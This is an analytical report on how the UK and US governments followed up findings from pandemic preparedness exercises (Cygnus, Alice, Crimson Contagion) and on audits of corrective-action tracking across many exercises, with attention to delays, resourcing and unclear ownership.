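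Officials had set early 2018 as the deadline to finish everything. In August 2017 Hammond warned the National Security Adviser, Mark Sedwill, that the main risk was pressure on resources in the health department, and that "there remains a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 Hunt and the Minister for the Cabinet Office, David Lidington, wrote to the subcommittee's members that much had been achieved but more remained to do. They proposed actions for another 12 months and promised an update in early 2019.

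This extension was partly due to new projects added in the second year, such as revising the 2011 national flu strategy and writing a standard for local forums. But the first year's projects were also unfinished. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Work programme forward look* (2018) attributed delays to "resourcing pressures and EU Exit work".

The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board discussed that paper on 14 November 2018. It had already postponed its September meeting, according to its *Minutes* (2018). Hammond, who chaired the meeting, said that planning for Britain's departure from the European Union had increased significantly over the past few months and would probably keep growing. She reminded members that prioritising some work should not mean neglecting the rest. The next meeting was due in early January, and its agenda included an update for ministers.

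The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board met on 27 November 2019, more than a year after its previous meeting. Members learned that ministers had not received their update in March. The board's *Minutes* (2019) record that officials blamed the gap on EU exit work and saw the coming change of government as a chance to "re-invigorate the board".

By then the ministerial subcommittee had not met since February 2017. The National Security Council took over its business in July 2019. The government described this change as an administrative consolidation of committees in its answer to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. In November 2019, the board's officials were still proposing to send the subcommittee a progress report the following March.

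Officials also used the word "completed" loosely in the documents prepared for the November 2019 meeting. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Work Programme Forward Look* (2019) listed the work on staff absence in critical industries as "completed", beside a note that someone was still checking the latest position. At the meeting, an official reported no further progress and said that the plan to send businesses a checklist was on hold. The papers also listed the standard for local forums as "completed", but members heard that it was almost complete.

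### How much no-deal planning explains

Operation Yellowhammer, the government's programme for coping if Britain left the European Union without an agreement, interrupted pandemic work in 2019. In January the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told a Cabinet Office minister that it was pausing all but a small number of essential activities to prepare for no deal. The health department's communications team and the officials reorganising the guidance also stopped their pandemic work. Hammond told the inquiry that the programme after Cygnus was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived because the government had paused "elements" of it for Yellowhammer, as The Independent reported.

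No-deal planning does not explain the earlier failures. In April 2017 the work plan omitted the measures against transmission, that August Hammond warned about resources, and early in 2018 the programme missed its first deadline, all before no-deal work increased sharply later that year. Hallett concludes that the programme would have been late even without Yellowhammer. The lead official's absence and the organisation's restructuring also slowed the NHS project in 2019.

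Yellowhammer probably stalled a programme that was already late. Without it, officials would have had 2019 to finish the social care guidance and revise the strategy. They might not have used the year well, given the resources the programme had received before.

Scotland's flu board also stopped meeting from November 2018 until at least June 2019, partly because of no-deal planning under Operation Yellowhammer. Yet 8 of the 22 Cygnus recommendations were incomplete in Scotland when the pandemic struck, compared with 14 for the UK as a whole in June 2020. The two governments may have judged completion differently, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute every gap to no-deal planning.

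The delay spread to Wales because officials there seem to have thought they should wait for the UK board to revise the 2011 strategy, and the board paused that revision. Northern Ireland suspended its work on surge guidance for all of 2019 and had not resumed it when Covid-19 arrived.

Emma Reed, the health department official who co-chaired the UK board, argued that preparing for no deal had briefly mattered more than finishing some of the pandemic projects, openDemocracy reported. ITV News' *Pandemic preparation was sidelined for no-deal Brexit planning* (2023) reports that, when asked why nobody had objected to stopping pandemic preparations, she contrasted a "real and considerable threat" with the "risk of a threat".

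This defence has some merit, because no-deal planners had a date to work towards, while a pandemic might have been decades away. But pandemic flu remained the top hazard in the government's risk assessment throughout, and the board that could have decided when to end the temporary pause didn't meet for a year. In November 2019 the health department still listed adult social care first among the areas it would not prioritise for the next six months.

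Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, told the inquiry that at least 32 events since 2009 had led the department to shift resources between competing demands. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had a fairly small team for responding to emergencies, and Hammond said that when many happened at once it had to set other work aside. Findings from exercises are especially likely to be set aside because the people responsible for carrying them out also have to respond to the next crisis.

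### The tally in June 2020

In June 2020, 44 months after the exercise, officials listed the status of its 22 lessons in a table. They counted 8 as fully addressed, 6 as partly addressed and 8 as ongoing. The examples below follow the status they gave each lesson.

| Official count | Number of lessons | Example | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully addressed | 8 | Clarify what the armed forces could contribute | Defence officials had identified possible tasks; the help available would depend on circumstances |
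| Partly addressed | 6 | Study the effects of closing schools | Draft legal power to close schools finished; other planning continued |
| Ongoing | 8 | Improve the capacity to manage excess deaths | Planning framework still in draft |

The finding on excess deaths had more support than most. Hunt and the Minister for the Cabinet Office both highlighted it in February 2017, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat was responsible for the project. In November 2018 an official told the board that the draft framework was almost complete. A year later the board had a first draft that still needed revision, and officials needed other departments' help to finish it. They set a new deadline of 31 March 2020. Ministers' backing and a named owner had got the work started, but completing it depended on several departments over several years.

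Officials finished a policy paper on how social care could cope with a surge, and an association of social services directors produced planning advice in 2018. But the health department never issued the guidance for care providers that was supposed to follow, and in November 2019 it had no plans to write any.

The official categories are only a rough measure of progress. Officials counted the lesson on staff absence as complete, although they had never sent businesses the checklist. They counted the lessons on triage and hospital surges as complete because the NHS had written briefing papers for senior medical and scientific advisers, but the operational guidance for hospitals was still in preparation in November 2019. They also counted a lesson about regular meetings between the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers as complete, noting that these were taking place during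 the Covid-19 response.

Some of the unfinished entries look worse than they were. The strategy for antiviral drugs was "ongoing" partly because officials kept it under permanent review, and the government did have a stockpile. Several other lessons, including those on communications, were on hold, but the summary had no category for paused work, so it counted them under the other headings.

None of these categories required a test of the remedy. The board had intended to run one, and in November 2019 its members favoured holding a new exercise in March or April 2020 to test the projects that were finished or nearly finished. A Ministry of Defence official thought this a resource-intensive way to add momentum, while a representative of the Department for Work and Pensions said that earlier exercises had driven progress. Covid-19 reached Britain before the exercise took place.

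### Exercise Alice

Eight months before Cygnus, the health department rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease much deadlier than seasonal flu, in Exercise Alice. By March 2016, the World Health Organization had received reports of 1,652 MERS cases and at least 591 deaths. Davies (2016) explained in *From the Chief Medical Officer to Participants in Exercise ALICE* that she had commissioned the exercise after a recent outbreak in South Korea.

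Alice was a one-day tabletop exercise, held in London on 15 February 2016 with 32 participants. In the scenario, a group of travellers came home from Saudi Arabia, and ten days later three of them went to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

Participants disagreed most about how to restrict people's movements. They used "quarantine" and "self-isolation" interchangeably, although they understood the first as compulsory and the second as voluntary. Some thought compulsory quarantine was impractical and worried about its legality. They discussed using hotels, as South Korea had, and asked for details of the roughly 17,000 people it had quarantined. They also debated screening travellers at ports and airports. They settled neither question and asked for further work on both.

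Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) listed 12 actions. They included an options plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan for sampling people in the community, a live system for tracking contacts, and a procedure for blood tests that laboratories could scale up. Others were smaller, such as an instructional video on protective equipment. The "Action allocation" column in the summary table was entirely blank.

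Nobody filled the column in later. According to Hallett, the health department was responsible for allocating the actions because it had commissioned the exercise. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the inquiry that some of the actions had been partly carried out. Officials never completed others, including the quarantine plan and the briefing paper on South Korea.

Seven years after the exercise, public bodies still gave different accounts of who should have acted. Reed told the inquiry that NHS England and Public Health England were responsible for responding to the recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *DHSC did not plan for pandemic quarantine measures despite 'system overload' warning*. The UK Health Security Agency, which holds Public Health England's records, said that some of the actions had been outside that body's remit. UKHSA (2023) also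 pointed to guidance that Public Health England had published on investigating suspected MERS cases and advising travellers. Both accounts could be accurate if the remaining actions belonged to NHS England, but someone would then have needed to tell NHS England that it was responsible for them.

Cost is a poor explanation for some of these failures. A briefing paper on another country's outbreak, for example, needs no legislation, building or stockpile, and an official could probably have written one within weeks. Follow-up on Alice stopped at the fourth of the seven steps, before funding came up.

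The health department did own one related project, which it had set up to investigate how East Asian countries quarantined people. It put the project on hold while prioritising its workload, and it was still on hold in 2020. The department's board had recognised in September 2016 that having to track or quarantine thousands of people would raise "significant issues".

### The officials' defence

Witnesses said that Cygnus had led to some action. The Readiness Board had met 12 times by November 2018. It had produced policy papers on hospital and social care. A new group of advisers on moral and ethical questions first met in October 2019, and officials later credited it with shaping the principles of fairness used in the Covid-19 response.

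Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had been reassured because there was "a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Hammond had warned 11 months before Hancock took office that the programme lacked resources, and the board stopped meeting about four months after he arrived. The board's existence could show that someone was responsible for acting on a finding, but Hancock also needed to know what work the board had completed.

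The draft legislation is the strongest part of the defence. In June 2020 officials wrote that the pandemic flu bill had "formed the initial basis" of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in March 2020. Hallett lists the draft bill among the completed work, but the minutes from November 2019 suggest that it was nearly but not quite finished. The UK government's clauses were ready, Scotland had yet to settle its clause on mental health, and Northern Ireland had only a first draft. Officials then had about four months to finish the bill and adapt it to a different disease.

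So the link to the Coronavirus Act is credible, and the draft probably saved time when it was short. But "initial basis" is the government's own description, and it doesn't specify how much of the draft survived. Work on the bill may have fared better than work on social care partly because ministers had asked for a particular document, and the board could see at each meeting which clauses were missing and who had to supply them.

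Ministers also argued that no-deal planning had helped. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said it had made the country "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could move to the pandemic response. The inquiry also heard that the planning had improved officials' understanding of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines. These benefits helped the response, but they did not replace the work on social care or quarantine.

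### The inquiry's verdict on exercises

Hallett also criticised the practice of exercising as a whole, finding that the governments of the UK had concentrated on running exercises and writing reports, which "became an end in themselves". Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised the issues of testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and the capacity of health and social care. As early as June 2003, after the outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, Exercise Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes.

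She gives several causes for the inaction. Departments moved staff to more urgent work. Officials wrote plans and created processes instead of building the means to deal with an outbreak, and used jargon and euphemism that disguised unfinished tasks. Ministers and officials changed jobs, taking their knowledge with them. She also suggests, more tentatively, that a lack of openness played a part.

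The evidence for the first cause is the strongest, because the minutes record why particular projects stopped. The evidence for euphemism is also good, because "completed" was used in different senses in November 2019. Staff turnover is harder to link to a given failure from the papers. Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from August 2016 to August 2020, which covered Cygnus and almost all of its aftermath, and the programme still stalled.

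Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. Outside experts would challenge the planning. Within six months of any civil emergency exercise, each government would have to set out what it would do about the findings and which body would do it. Under that rule, officials would have had to fill in the last column of the Alice table, but they could still have assigned an action and then paused it.

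### Would full implementation have helped?

Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if her proposed system of exercises had existed in 2019 and governments had properly implemented the lessons of past ones. That is a broader claim than saying that implementing the 22 lessons from Cygnus would have made the difference.

Cygnus was seriously limited because it covered only treatment and escalation, two of the five phases in the government's flu pandemic strategy. The others were detection, assessment and recovery. By the seventh week of the imaginary outbreak, the virus had spread throughout the country, so participants could not practise stopping or slowing it at the start. No exercise in the UK before 2020 tested compulsory social distancing, a lockdown, mass contact tracing or mass testing.

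Officials could therefore have completed every Cygnus lesson and still had no system for testing millions of people. Two of the lessons covered distributing flu drugs, which would not have treated a coronavirus. Participants had also assumed that Britons abroad would come home only for medical care, and nobody had assessed what a pandemic would do to borders and travel.

Other lessons would have applied to almost any severe respiratory disease. Hospitals would have needed to discharge patients, care homes would have needed staff and guidance, and local authorities would have had to manage more deaths. The unfinished work on social care is probably the clearest loss from the Cygnus programme, although no one can calculate from the inquiry's evidence how many lives finishing it would have saved.

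Alice came closer to the problem of 2020, but on a small scale. Duncan Selbie, who led Public Health England, told the inquiry that for dangerous infections of this kind "large scale" meant a few hundred cases, and that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing. A quarantine plan designed for 650 contacts would have needed far more staff, laboratories and accommodation to work nationally. Most of the 12 actions called for documents, and their recommendations would still have needed funding.

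After its MERS outbreak, South Korea invested in more hospital beds, isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it detected Covid-19 cases and isolated people who might be infectious. The British health department acknowledged in September 2020 that a fuller understanding of the Asian response "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier". The briefing paper that Exercise Alice had called for could have supplied some of that understanding four years earlier.

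The study of more radical measures against transmission might have mattered more than either set of lessons, because ministers had asked for it without limiting it to a few hundred cases. It could have combined the national scale of Cygnus with the questions about quarantine from Alice. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had made that connection and gone on to ask how Britain might slow or halt a new disease capable of causing a pandemic. Even if the study had found that the measures were too costly or that the public would not accept them, ministers would have had the arguments and estimates before they needed to decide.

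## Crimson Contagion and the pandemic that followed

Crimson Contagion, a large influenza exercise in the United States, ended about five months before the country's first confirmed case of Covid-19, whereas British officials had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and the pandemic. In the Crimson Contagion scenario, as in the real pandemic, a new respiratory virus spread from China, travellers carried it to the United States, and nobody had a matching vaccine.

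### The 2019 series

FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, normally leads the federal response to a disaster. During the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that the government had little practice at emergencies led by another department, and it designed the series around that problem. HHS held an internal tabletop exercise in January 2019, a second with Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies and states in May. A functional exercise followed from 13 to 16 August.

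HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists in China catch H7N9, a bird flu virus that has begun to pass easily between people, and fly home. Doctors detect the first American case in Chicago. The government's stockpiled H7N9 vaccine doesn't match the new strain and can serve only as a first, "priming" dose. The forecast for the United States is 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalisations and 586,000 deaths.

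Twelve states and 19 federal departments and agencies took part in Crimson Contagion, along with 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and more than 100 private organisations. Over 35 operations centres opened. Controllers in Washington played the roles of absent states and agencies, and evaluators later compared what participants did with what the plans required.

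Like Cygnus, Crimson Contagion began in the seventh week of its scenario, 47 days after the first American case. By that point in the scenario, HHS had declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. In the real pandemic, 47 days after the first American case was 8 March 2020.

### What HHS found

HHS sorted its findings under seven headings, beginning with legal authority. A 2016 presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response to a pandemic but gave it no means of assigning work to other departments or paying them for it. A 2003 directive put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of domestic incidents. Participants therefore didn't know whether to expect tasks from HHS or FEMA. They were also unsure whether a pandemic qualified under the Stafford Act, which releases federal disaster money. The act's definition of an "emergency"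 was probably broad enough, but its definition of a "major disaster" didn't mention pandemics.

The Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, raised similar doubts. HHS itself was inconsistent, counting the response to an influenza pandemic as national defence in one passage of the report but noting in another that the definition does not explicitly include health care resources.

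Participants estimated that manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new strain appeared, but extra money from Congress could take two months or more to arrive. States also wanted to redirect federal grants they already held. HHS agreed orally to lift the restrictions for 30 days but never confirmed this in writing during the exercise, and the states could not have spent the money without that confirmation.

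According to the planning findings, two federal plans, from 2017 and 2018, named HHS as the leader but did not describe how the government would organise itself. Some officials thought HHS would run everything, while others thought it would run the medical response and leave the wider consequences to FEMA. When participants tried the second arrangement, the states could not tell whom to report to. Staff working from home were short of laptops and secure connections. State plans for rationing medical care ranged from mature to non-existent.

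Conference calls with obscure titles and incomplete invitation lists hampered coordination. Several states sent questions that nobody answered, even after the exercise controllers intervened. However, 24 of the 29 federal departments and agencies invited to a virtual policy meeting took part without significant technical trouble, and HHS staff posted to FEMA's operations centre gave useful advice.

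HHS reported under "situational assessment" (knowing what is happening) that its information system could not exchange data with FEMA's, so staff had to copy requests from one to the other by hand. The two agencies also sent competing briefs to the National Security Council. Senior officials had agreed at an earlier tabletop exercise that HHS would coordinate this material, and they confirmed at the May seminar that HHS would write a single brief. On the second day of the August exercise, FEMA still sent its own brief in the usual format, with some different information. FEMA had not changed its routine despite the agreement, although a single brief would have cost very little.

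The exercise found that the country could not make enough protective equipment, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and HHS expected other countries to keep their supplies for their own citizens. States wrote their requests for supplies as essays, weren't sure which part of HHS should receive them, and sent duplicates when nobody replied. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine, which it believed already belonged to it. HHS refused after making its own assessment of conditions there.

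The last group, on public information, dealt mainly with schools. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, recommended delaying the opening of schools by six weeks, but local districts made their own decisions, and the differences between them caused confusion. Chicago's health department roughly estimated the cost of closures at $40 million a week. States worried about children who depended on school meals and were less willing to follow the CDC's advice without a promise of emergency funds.

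Some of this confusion came from the exercise itself. HHS acknowledged that officials would probably have settled the details of the conference calls by the 47th day of a real response, and that the CDC had not used all its normal systems for sharing information. The findings on law and manufacturing are more reliable, since they didn't depend on how well anyone performed that week.

### Who could have fixed what

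The table separates the main proposals by who would have had to act.

| Heading | HHS and its agencies | Other departments or the White House | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Propose a way to combine the existing laws and policies | Reconcile the conflicting directives | Change the law where directives were not enough |
| Funding | Write rules for using grants in an emergency | Budget office to consider a $10 billion contingency fund | Provide that money and refill the Public Health Emergency Fund |
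| Planning | Help revise the two federal plans | FEMA to share that work; the federal personnel office to help with advice on remote working | – |
| Coordination | Answer states' questions promptly and report progress | FEMA to help publish a clear schedule of calls | – |
| Situational assessment | Explain which data and documents staff could share | FEMA to contribute to one brief and help link the information systems | – |
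| Resources | Adopt a standard request form; explain how it would judge requests | Clarify the Defense Production Act | Pay for faster purchasing and domestic manufacturing |
| Public information | Explain school closures and their effects with the states | Agriculture Department to explain how to obtain food when schools close | – |

Some of these assignments are inferences. In the resources section, HHS's recommendations to expand domestic manufacturing, increase purchasing funds and set priorities for scarce supplies have no named owner, although elsewhere the report suggests that HHS consider drafting a law on manufacturing. Many recommendations are only that an agency "should consider" something. The report has no deadlines and no improvement plan of the kind FEMA recommends, though HHS may have tracked the work in its corrective action programme.

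### From the draft to the pandemic

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, part of an October 2019 draft that later leaked, already included the main findings on conflicting laws, lack of money, confused supply requests and the inadequate supply chain. The draft states that the supply chain "cannot meet" the demands of a global pandemic. The final report's summary has "may not meet", but its detailed section keeps "cannot".

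The dates leave little time for repairs:

- 13–16 August 2019: the functional exercise takes place.
- October 2019: HHS circulates the draft report.
- 9 December 2019: Robert Kadlec, the HHS assistant secretary who directed the exercise, dates his foreword.
- 30 December 2019: the CDC learns of a new disease in China.
- January 2020: HHS completes the final report.
- 21 January 2020: the United States confirms its first case of Covid-19.

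HHS officials told GAO that they could not address the findings because they were busy responding to Covid-19. FEMA officials said that they could not put solutions in place before the response began. GAO first reported both statements in June 2020 and repeated them in *Biodefense* (2021). These explanations are credible for 2020, but they don't account for what either agency did between October and December 2019. GAO did not check the status of individual corrective actions, so the agencies may have made small fixes that it did not record.

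### Unclear leadership

HHS led the federal response at first, through a White House task force that Vice President Mike Pence took over on 26 February. On 18 March President Trump ordered the head of FEMA to lead the response, and the White House announced the change the next day. *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, quotes a FEMA official on the "surreal experience reorganizing the government in two hours". CBS News reported that the Health Secretary, Alex Azar, texted Kadlec on 20 March that "anything I say is not an order" and that everything was subject to FEMA's processes.

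The confusion inside HHS also matched the exercise. Officials were unsure whether the CDC or Kadlec's preparedness office was in charge. Kadlec, the official who knew the exercise's findings best, learned from a news report on 2 March that Azar had chosen him to lead the department's response. The task force then stopped including him in its meetings.

HHS's proposed remedy would have solved only part of this problem. The department had asked for the powers and money to lead other departments, and stronger powers might have made the move to FEMA unnecessary. But they would not have stopped a president from changing leaders, and officials told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the response eventually improved after the change. HHS's proposal also calls for some caution because it would have increased the department's own authority. HHS also recommended that future exercises examine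 the politics of managing a pandemic, which looks more useful in hindsight.

Agencies made one hurried fix on 13 March, when they issued a version of the 2018 pandemic plan adapted to Covid-19. According to GAO, it set out coordinating structures for each phase, with options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. The plan still named HHS as leader, but the President replaced HHS in that role five days later. Also on 13 March, he declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, which released disaster relief money. Resolving the legal question that participants had left open in August therefore required a presidential decision but no new law.

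### Requests and shortages

In March, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of emergency medical supplies, divided protective equipment among the states by population. California received 17.5% of the N95 respirators (close-fitting filter masks) it requested, and New Jersey received less than 5%. Wyoming got over 1,000% more than it asked for. North Dakota, which had requested no protective equipment, got more than 73,000 respirators. Many deliveries took over a week, and others arrived without notice or any description of the contents.

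In the exercise, HHS had turned down a state's request because it disagreed about what the state needed, while in 2020 the stockpile paid little attention to need. Both cases raised the question of who should decide how much each state received, and on what basis. HHS had recommended a national strategy for allocating scarce supplies and a published method for judging requests. On 19 April the stockpile delivered the last of the equipment it held for states, and officials decided to allocate by need from then on, but they still had no formula for doing so. A standard request form, the easiest of the proposed fixes, would have made requests simpler to compare but would not have settled who should decide the amounts or how.

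It would not have supplied more respirators either. The stockpile held 12.5 million in January 2020, many of them expired. The CDC had estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a pandemic, so the stockpile held less than 1% of even the lower figure. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) attributes the shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies to low domestic production and high global demand, much as HHS had predicted. The government awarded its first large contracts for respirators on 21 March, and deliveries began in May.

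### The flights from Wuhan

One early failure came in an area the exercise did not cover. Between 28 January and 17 February 2020, the State Department brought home about 1,100 citizens from Wuhan and from a cruise ship in Japan, and HHS quarantined them at five military sites. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) describes what happened at March Air Reserve Base in California, where the first flight landed on 29 January.

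Three parts of HHS were involved: the CDC, Kadlec's office and the Administration for Children and Families, which runs the repatriation programme. Kadlec's office took control on the day the plane arrived, but its staff at the base believed they were supporting the other two. Its management team did not deploy until 31 January. HHS lawyers had decided the flights were an evacuation, so the Administration for Children and Families stopped following the national repatriation plan. The CDC said nobody had told it about this decision.

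The CDC first asked the passengers to stay voluntarily for 72 hours. One of them tried to leave before the CDC issued a compulsory 14-day quarantine order on 31 January. Staff used protective equipment inconsistently, and an HHS official told them to take it off because it created "bad optics".

HHS had not included repatriation in its pandemic exercises. Crimson Contagion began on the 47th day of its scenario, and by that point in the real pandemic the repatriation flights were over. A reader of the August findings might have expected the department's agencies to get in one another's way, but no recommendation covered who should meet a plane or run a quarantine site. HHS could have completed every recommendation and still been unprepared for repatriation. Finalising an earlier agreement might have helped more. Draft guidance from Kadlec's office referred to a March 2018 agreement giving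 the office operational control of emergency repatriations, but the Administration for Children and Families said that it and Kadlec's office had never finalised it.

The after-action report also has no finding about developing or distributing a new diagnostic test. During the pandemic, the CDC's faulty test kits delayed testing by at least three weeks.

### Did officials ignore the warnings?

The Senate Homeland Security Committee concluded that the government knew shortages were coming and "failed to take needed action". This criticism is too harsh about the largest changes, which the government had only five months to make after the exercise. According to the British guidance, a system-wide change takes at least a year. HHS could not have built a domestic mask industry by January 2020, and Congress was unlikely to create a $10 billion fund within weeks of a draft report that HHS had marked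 "do not distribute".

The failure to make smaller repairs is harder to excuse. FEMA already had a resource request form that HHS could have adopted. During the exercise, many state press officers missed a call because neither the CDC nor Kadlec's office had their contact details. Staff could have collected those details in a few weeks, and could have put rules on emergency grants in writing just as quickly. These fixes would have made the spring of 2020 more orderly but probably would not have changed its course.

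HHS could also have acted on the exercise's findings before fixing the problems it had found. It had just concluded that it would need more than $10 billion at once and that delay would let other countries buy the available supplies. Azar told the committee that he had warned the White House budget office in early February that the government would need a large sum. The administration asked Congress for money on 24 February, 34 days after the first confirmed case, and the first large respirator contracts took another 26 days. In early February the State Department sent 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China on repatriation flights. In the middle of the month HHS was still reporting internally "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains".

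The charge that officials ignored the warnings is most justified for these weeks, though it applies to some officials more than others. Azar had asked for money, but the budget office wrote on 24 February that a lack of resources had not held back any agency. Many federal officials later told the committee otherwise.

Most of the findings weren't new in August 2019, which also weakens the agencies' explanation. The stockpile had never replaced the protective equipment it sent out during the 2009 flu pandemic, because it lacked the money. A 2017 memorandum to a White House budget official warned that protective equipment would probably run short and that there was no plan for deciding between competing requests. When the committee reported, three GAO recommendations had been open for more than a decade. They covered the division of roles between HHS and Homeland Security, coordination with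 the states, and compatible information systems. In a sample of 19 after-action reports from 2009 to 2019, GAO counted 155 weaknesses involving more than one department, most of which concerned coordination or information.

The agencies and Congress had had years to act on these older problems. The committee's staff worked for a Democratic chairman and were judging a Republican administration, but they also faulted earlier administrations in their findings on preparedness. Congress had put no new money into the Public Health Emergency Fund since 1999. In August 2021, two years after the exercise, officials were still revising the federal plan for biological incidents to include the lessons of Crimson Contagion and the pandemic.

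## Audits of follow-up across many exercises

People remember Cygnus, Alice and Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed them. Most exercises are not followed by a disaster, and their reports stay in departmental files. Auditors examine the exercises in a chosen programme or period, including the obscure ones, so their work is a better guide to what usually happens after an exercise. Auditors can also calculate a completion rate, the share of findings that an organisation has dealt with, but few audits include one.

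### Exercises without reports

For its 2021 biodefence review, GAO identified 74 exercises on biological incidents that Homeland Security, Defense, HHS or Agriculture had held with at least one other federal department between 2009 and 2019. There were at least three every year. Five series accounted for 21 of the exercises, and exercises in a series typically share a scenario, so there was less variety than a count of 74 might imply.

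GAO could obtain after-action reports or other detailed documents for only 42 of the 74. Among the reasons agencies gave were that nobody had written a report, that they could find no record of one, or that they had no authority to release it and could not establish who did. The gaps were uneven across the 71 exercises whose scenario was known:

| Scenario | Exercises | With documents |
|---|---|---|
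| Deliberate attack on people | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Animal or plant disease | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Natural influenza | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Other natural human disease | 13 | 4 (31%) |

Covid-19 would belong in the last row, which has the least complete records. Only four of the thirteen exercises in that row left papers that an auditor could read, but thirteen is too few to show that agencies took less care over such outbreaks.

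The armed services had similar trouble a generation earlier. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) examined how the four services and the Joint Staff collected and used lessons from major exercises and operations. Over a year the auditors covered 36 organisations, from headquarters to individual ships. Marine Corps officials estimated that they received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. One Air Force command collected only five lessons from all its units' exercises and operations in 1991. A wing under that command had recorded in its own database that radar systems identified friendly aircraft as hostile, but the wing's staff didn't know that the command had a lessons programme.

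Agencies don't always complete a report after a real emergency either. In 2020, GAO found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019.

Missing reports also distort completion rates. A finding that nobody recorded isn't counted, so an organisation that reports on fewer of its exercises doesn't look any worse.

### What 19 reports contained

GAO chose 11 reports on exercises from the documents it had and added 8 on real responses to the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika. Together, the reports contained 507 findings. Of these, 225 (44%) were interagency findings, which concerned the work of two or more federal departments. The interagency findings included 70 strengths and 155 weaknesses, and GAO sorted the weaknesses by the objectives of the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy.

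| Objective | Weaknesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the response and its resources | 54 | In the 2014 Ebola response, the CDC and the State Department had trouble coordinating procedures to protect responders |
| Manage information | 52 | In a 2010 anthrax exercise, state and local bodies needed to know more about what information each federal agency required |
| Develop, exercise and update plans and capabilities | 22 | In a 2015 anthrax exercise, the government lacked the capacity to expand its response to an attack |
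| Other, including public messaging and work with foreign governments | 27 | – |

Coordination and information accounted for 68% of the weaknesses. The 44% figure is probably higher than it would be for exercises in general, because GAO chose exercises with many federal participants, which were more likely to expose problems between departments.

A more serious limit is that GAO did not check whether anyone had carried out the corrective actions for individual findings. Some of the 155 weaknesses may have been fixed within months, so the total is not a count of failures to act. GAO instead asked the departments what they had done about the broad categories of weakness. Officials from Homeland Security and Agriculture pointed to new plans and strategies, and some credited exercises with steady improvement since 2009. New plans might have dealt with many of the 22 planning weaknesses, but the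 Crimson Contagion exercise showed in 2019 that two of the plans the officials named left unclear who would lead a pandemic response.

The exercises also left some capabilities untested. Of the 42 exercises with documents, 28 had reports that named the capabilities being tested. None of the 28 listed supply chain security, and only four individual exercises and one series listed logistics. Even if agencies had acted on every finding, they could still have been unaware of many of the supply problems of 2020 until the pandemic.

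### Who can make departments act

Officials from all four departments told GAO that no interagency mechanism ensured that agencies implemented corrective actions. Each department head answers only for that department, which can work when a finding concerns one department's laboratories. When a finding involves more than one department, the problem will remain if one does its share of the work and another does nothing. Homeland Security officials described an informal substitute, in which the planners of each exercise take up problems exposed by the previous one. This depends on the planners knowing about those problems, and two public health associations worried that lessons did not pass from one administration to the next.

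The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) described FEMA's central database of corrective actions, the Corrective Action Program. After a national exercise, the participants met and assigned each corrective action to a person or agency, and FEMA entered the actions in the database. Each agency then tracked its own actions and decided whether to carry them out. FEMA could not enforce them. Some agencies never named anyone to update the system, and when a contact left, the agency often failed to name a replacement. FEMA managers said that participants put more effort into running exercises than into correcting the problems they revealed.

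The inspector general, Homeland Security's internal watchdog, wanted regulations requiring agencies to report their progress. FEMA instead proposed working with the White House on another way to strengthen follow-up, and the inspector general accepted the proposal.

FEMA's lack of authority over other departments explains only part of the problem, because FEMA also did not complete and validate the corrective actions assigned to itself. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012) found that the agency was missing chances to improve as a result, and that it had given its staff no clear guidance on tracking the actions or on which to finish first. FEMA accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations, including that its exercise steering committee meet regularly.

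A 2009 GAO recommendation on tracking actions from exercises for the most senior officials is marked "Closed – Implemented". The entry cites a January 2012 update from FEMA, which reported that White House staff were committed to tracking the actions and that the process was going into a plan still under revision. The update is evidence only of an intention to track them. In December 2014, GAO found that departments monitored their own corrective actions from national exercises but did not report the status. In 2020, a GAO review that dealt with disasters found that FEMA still had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions.

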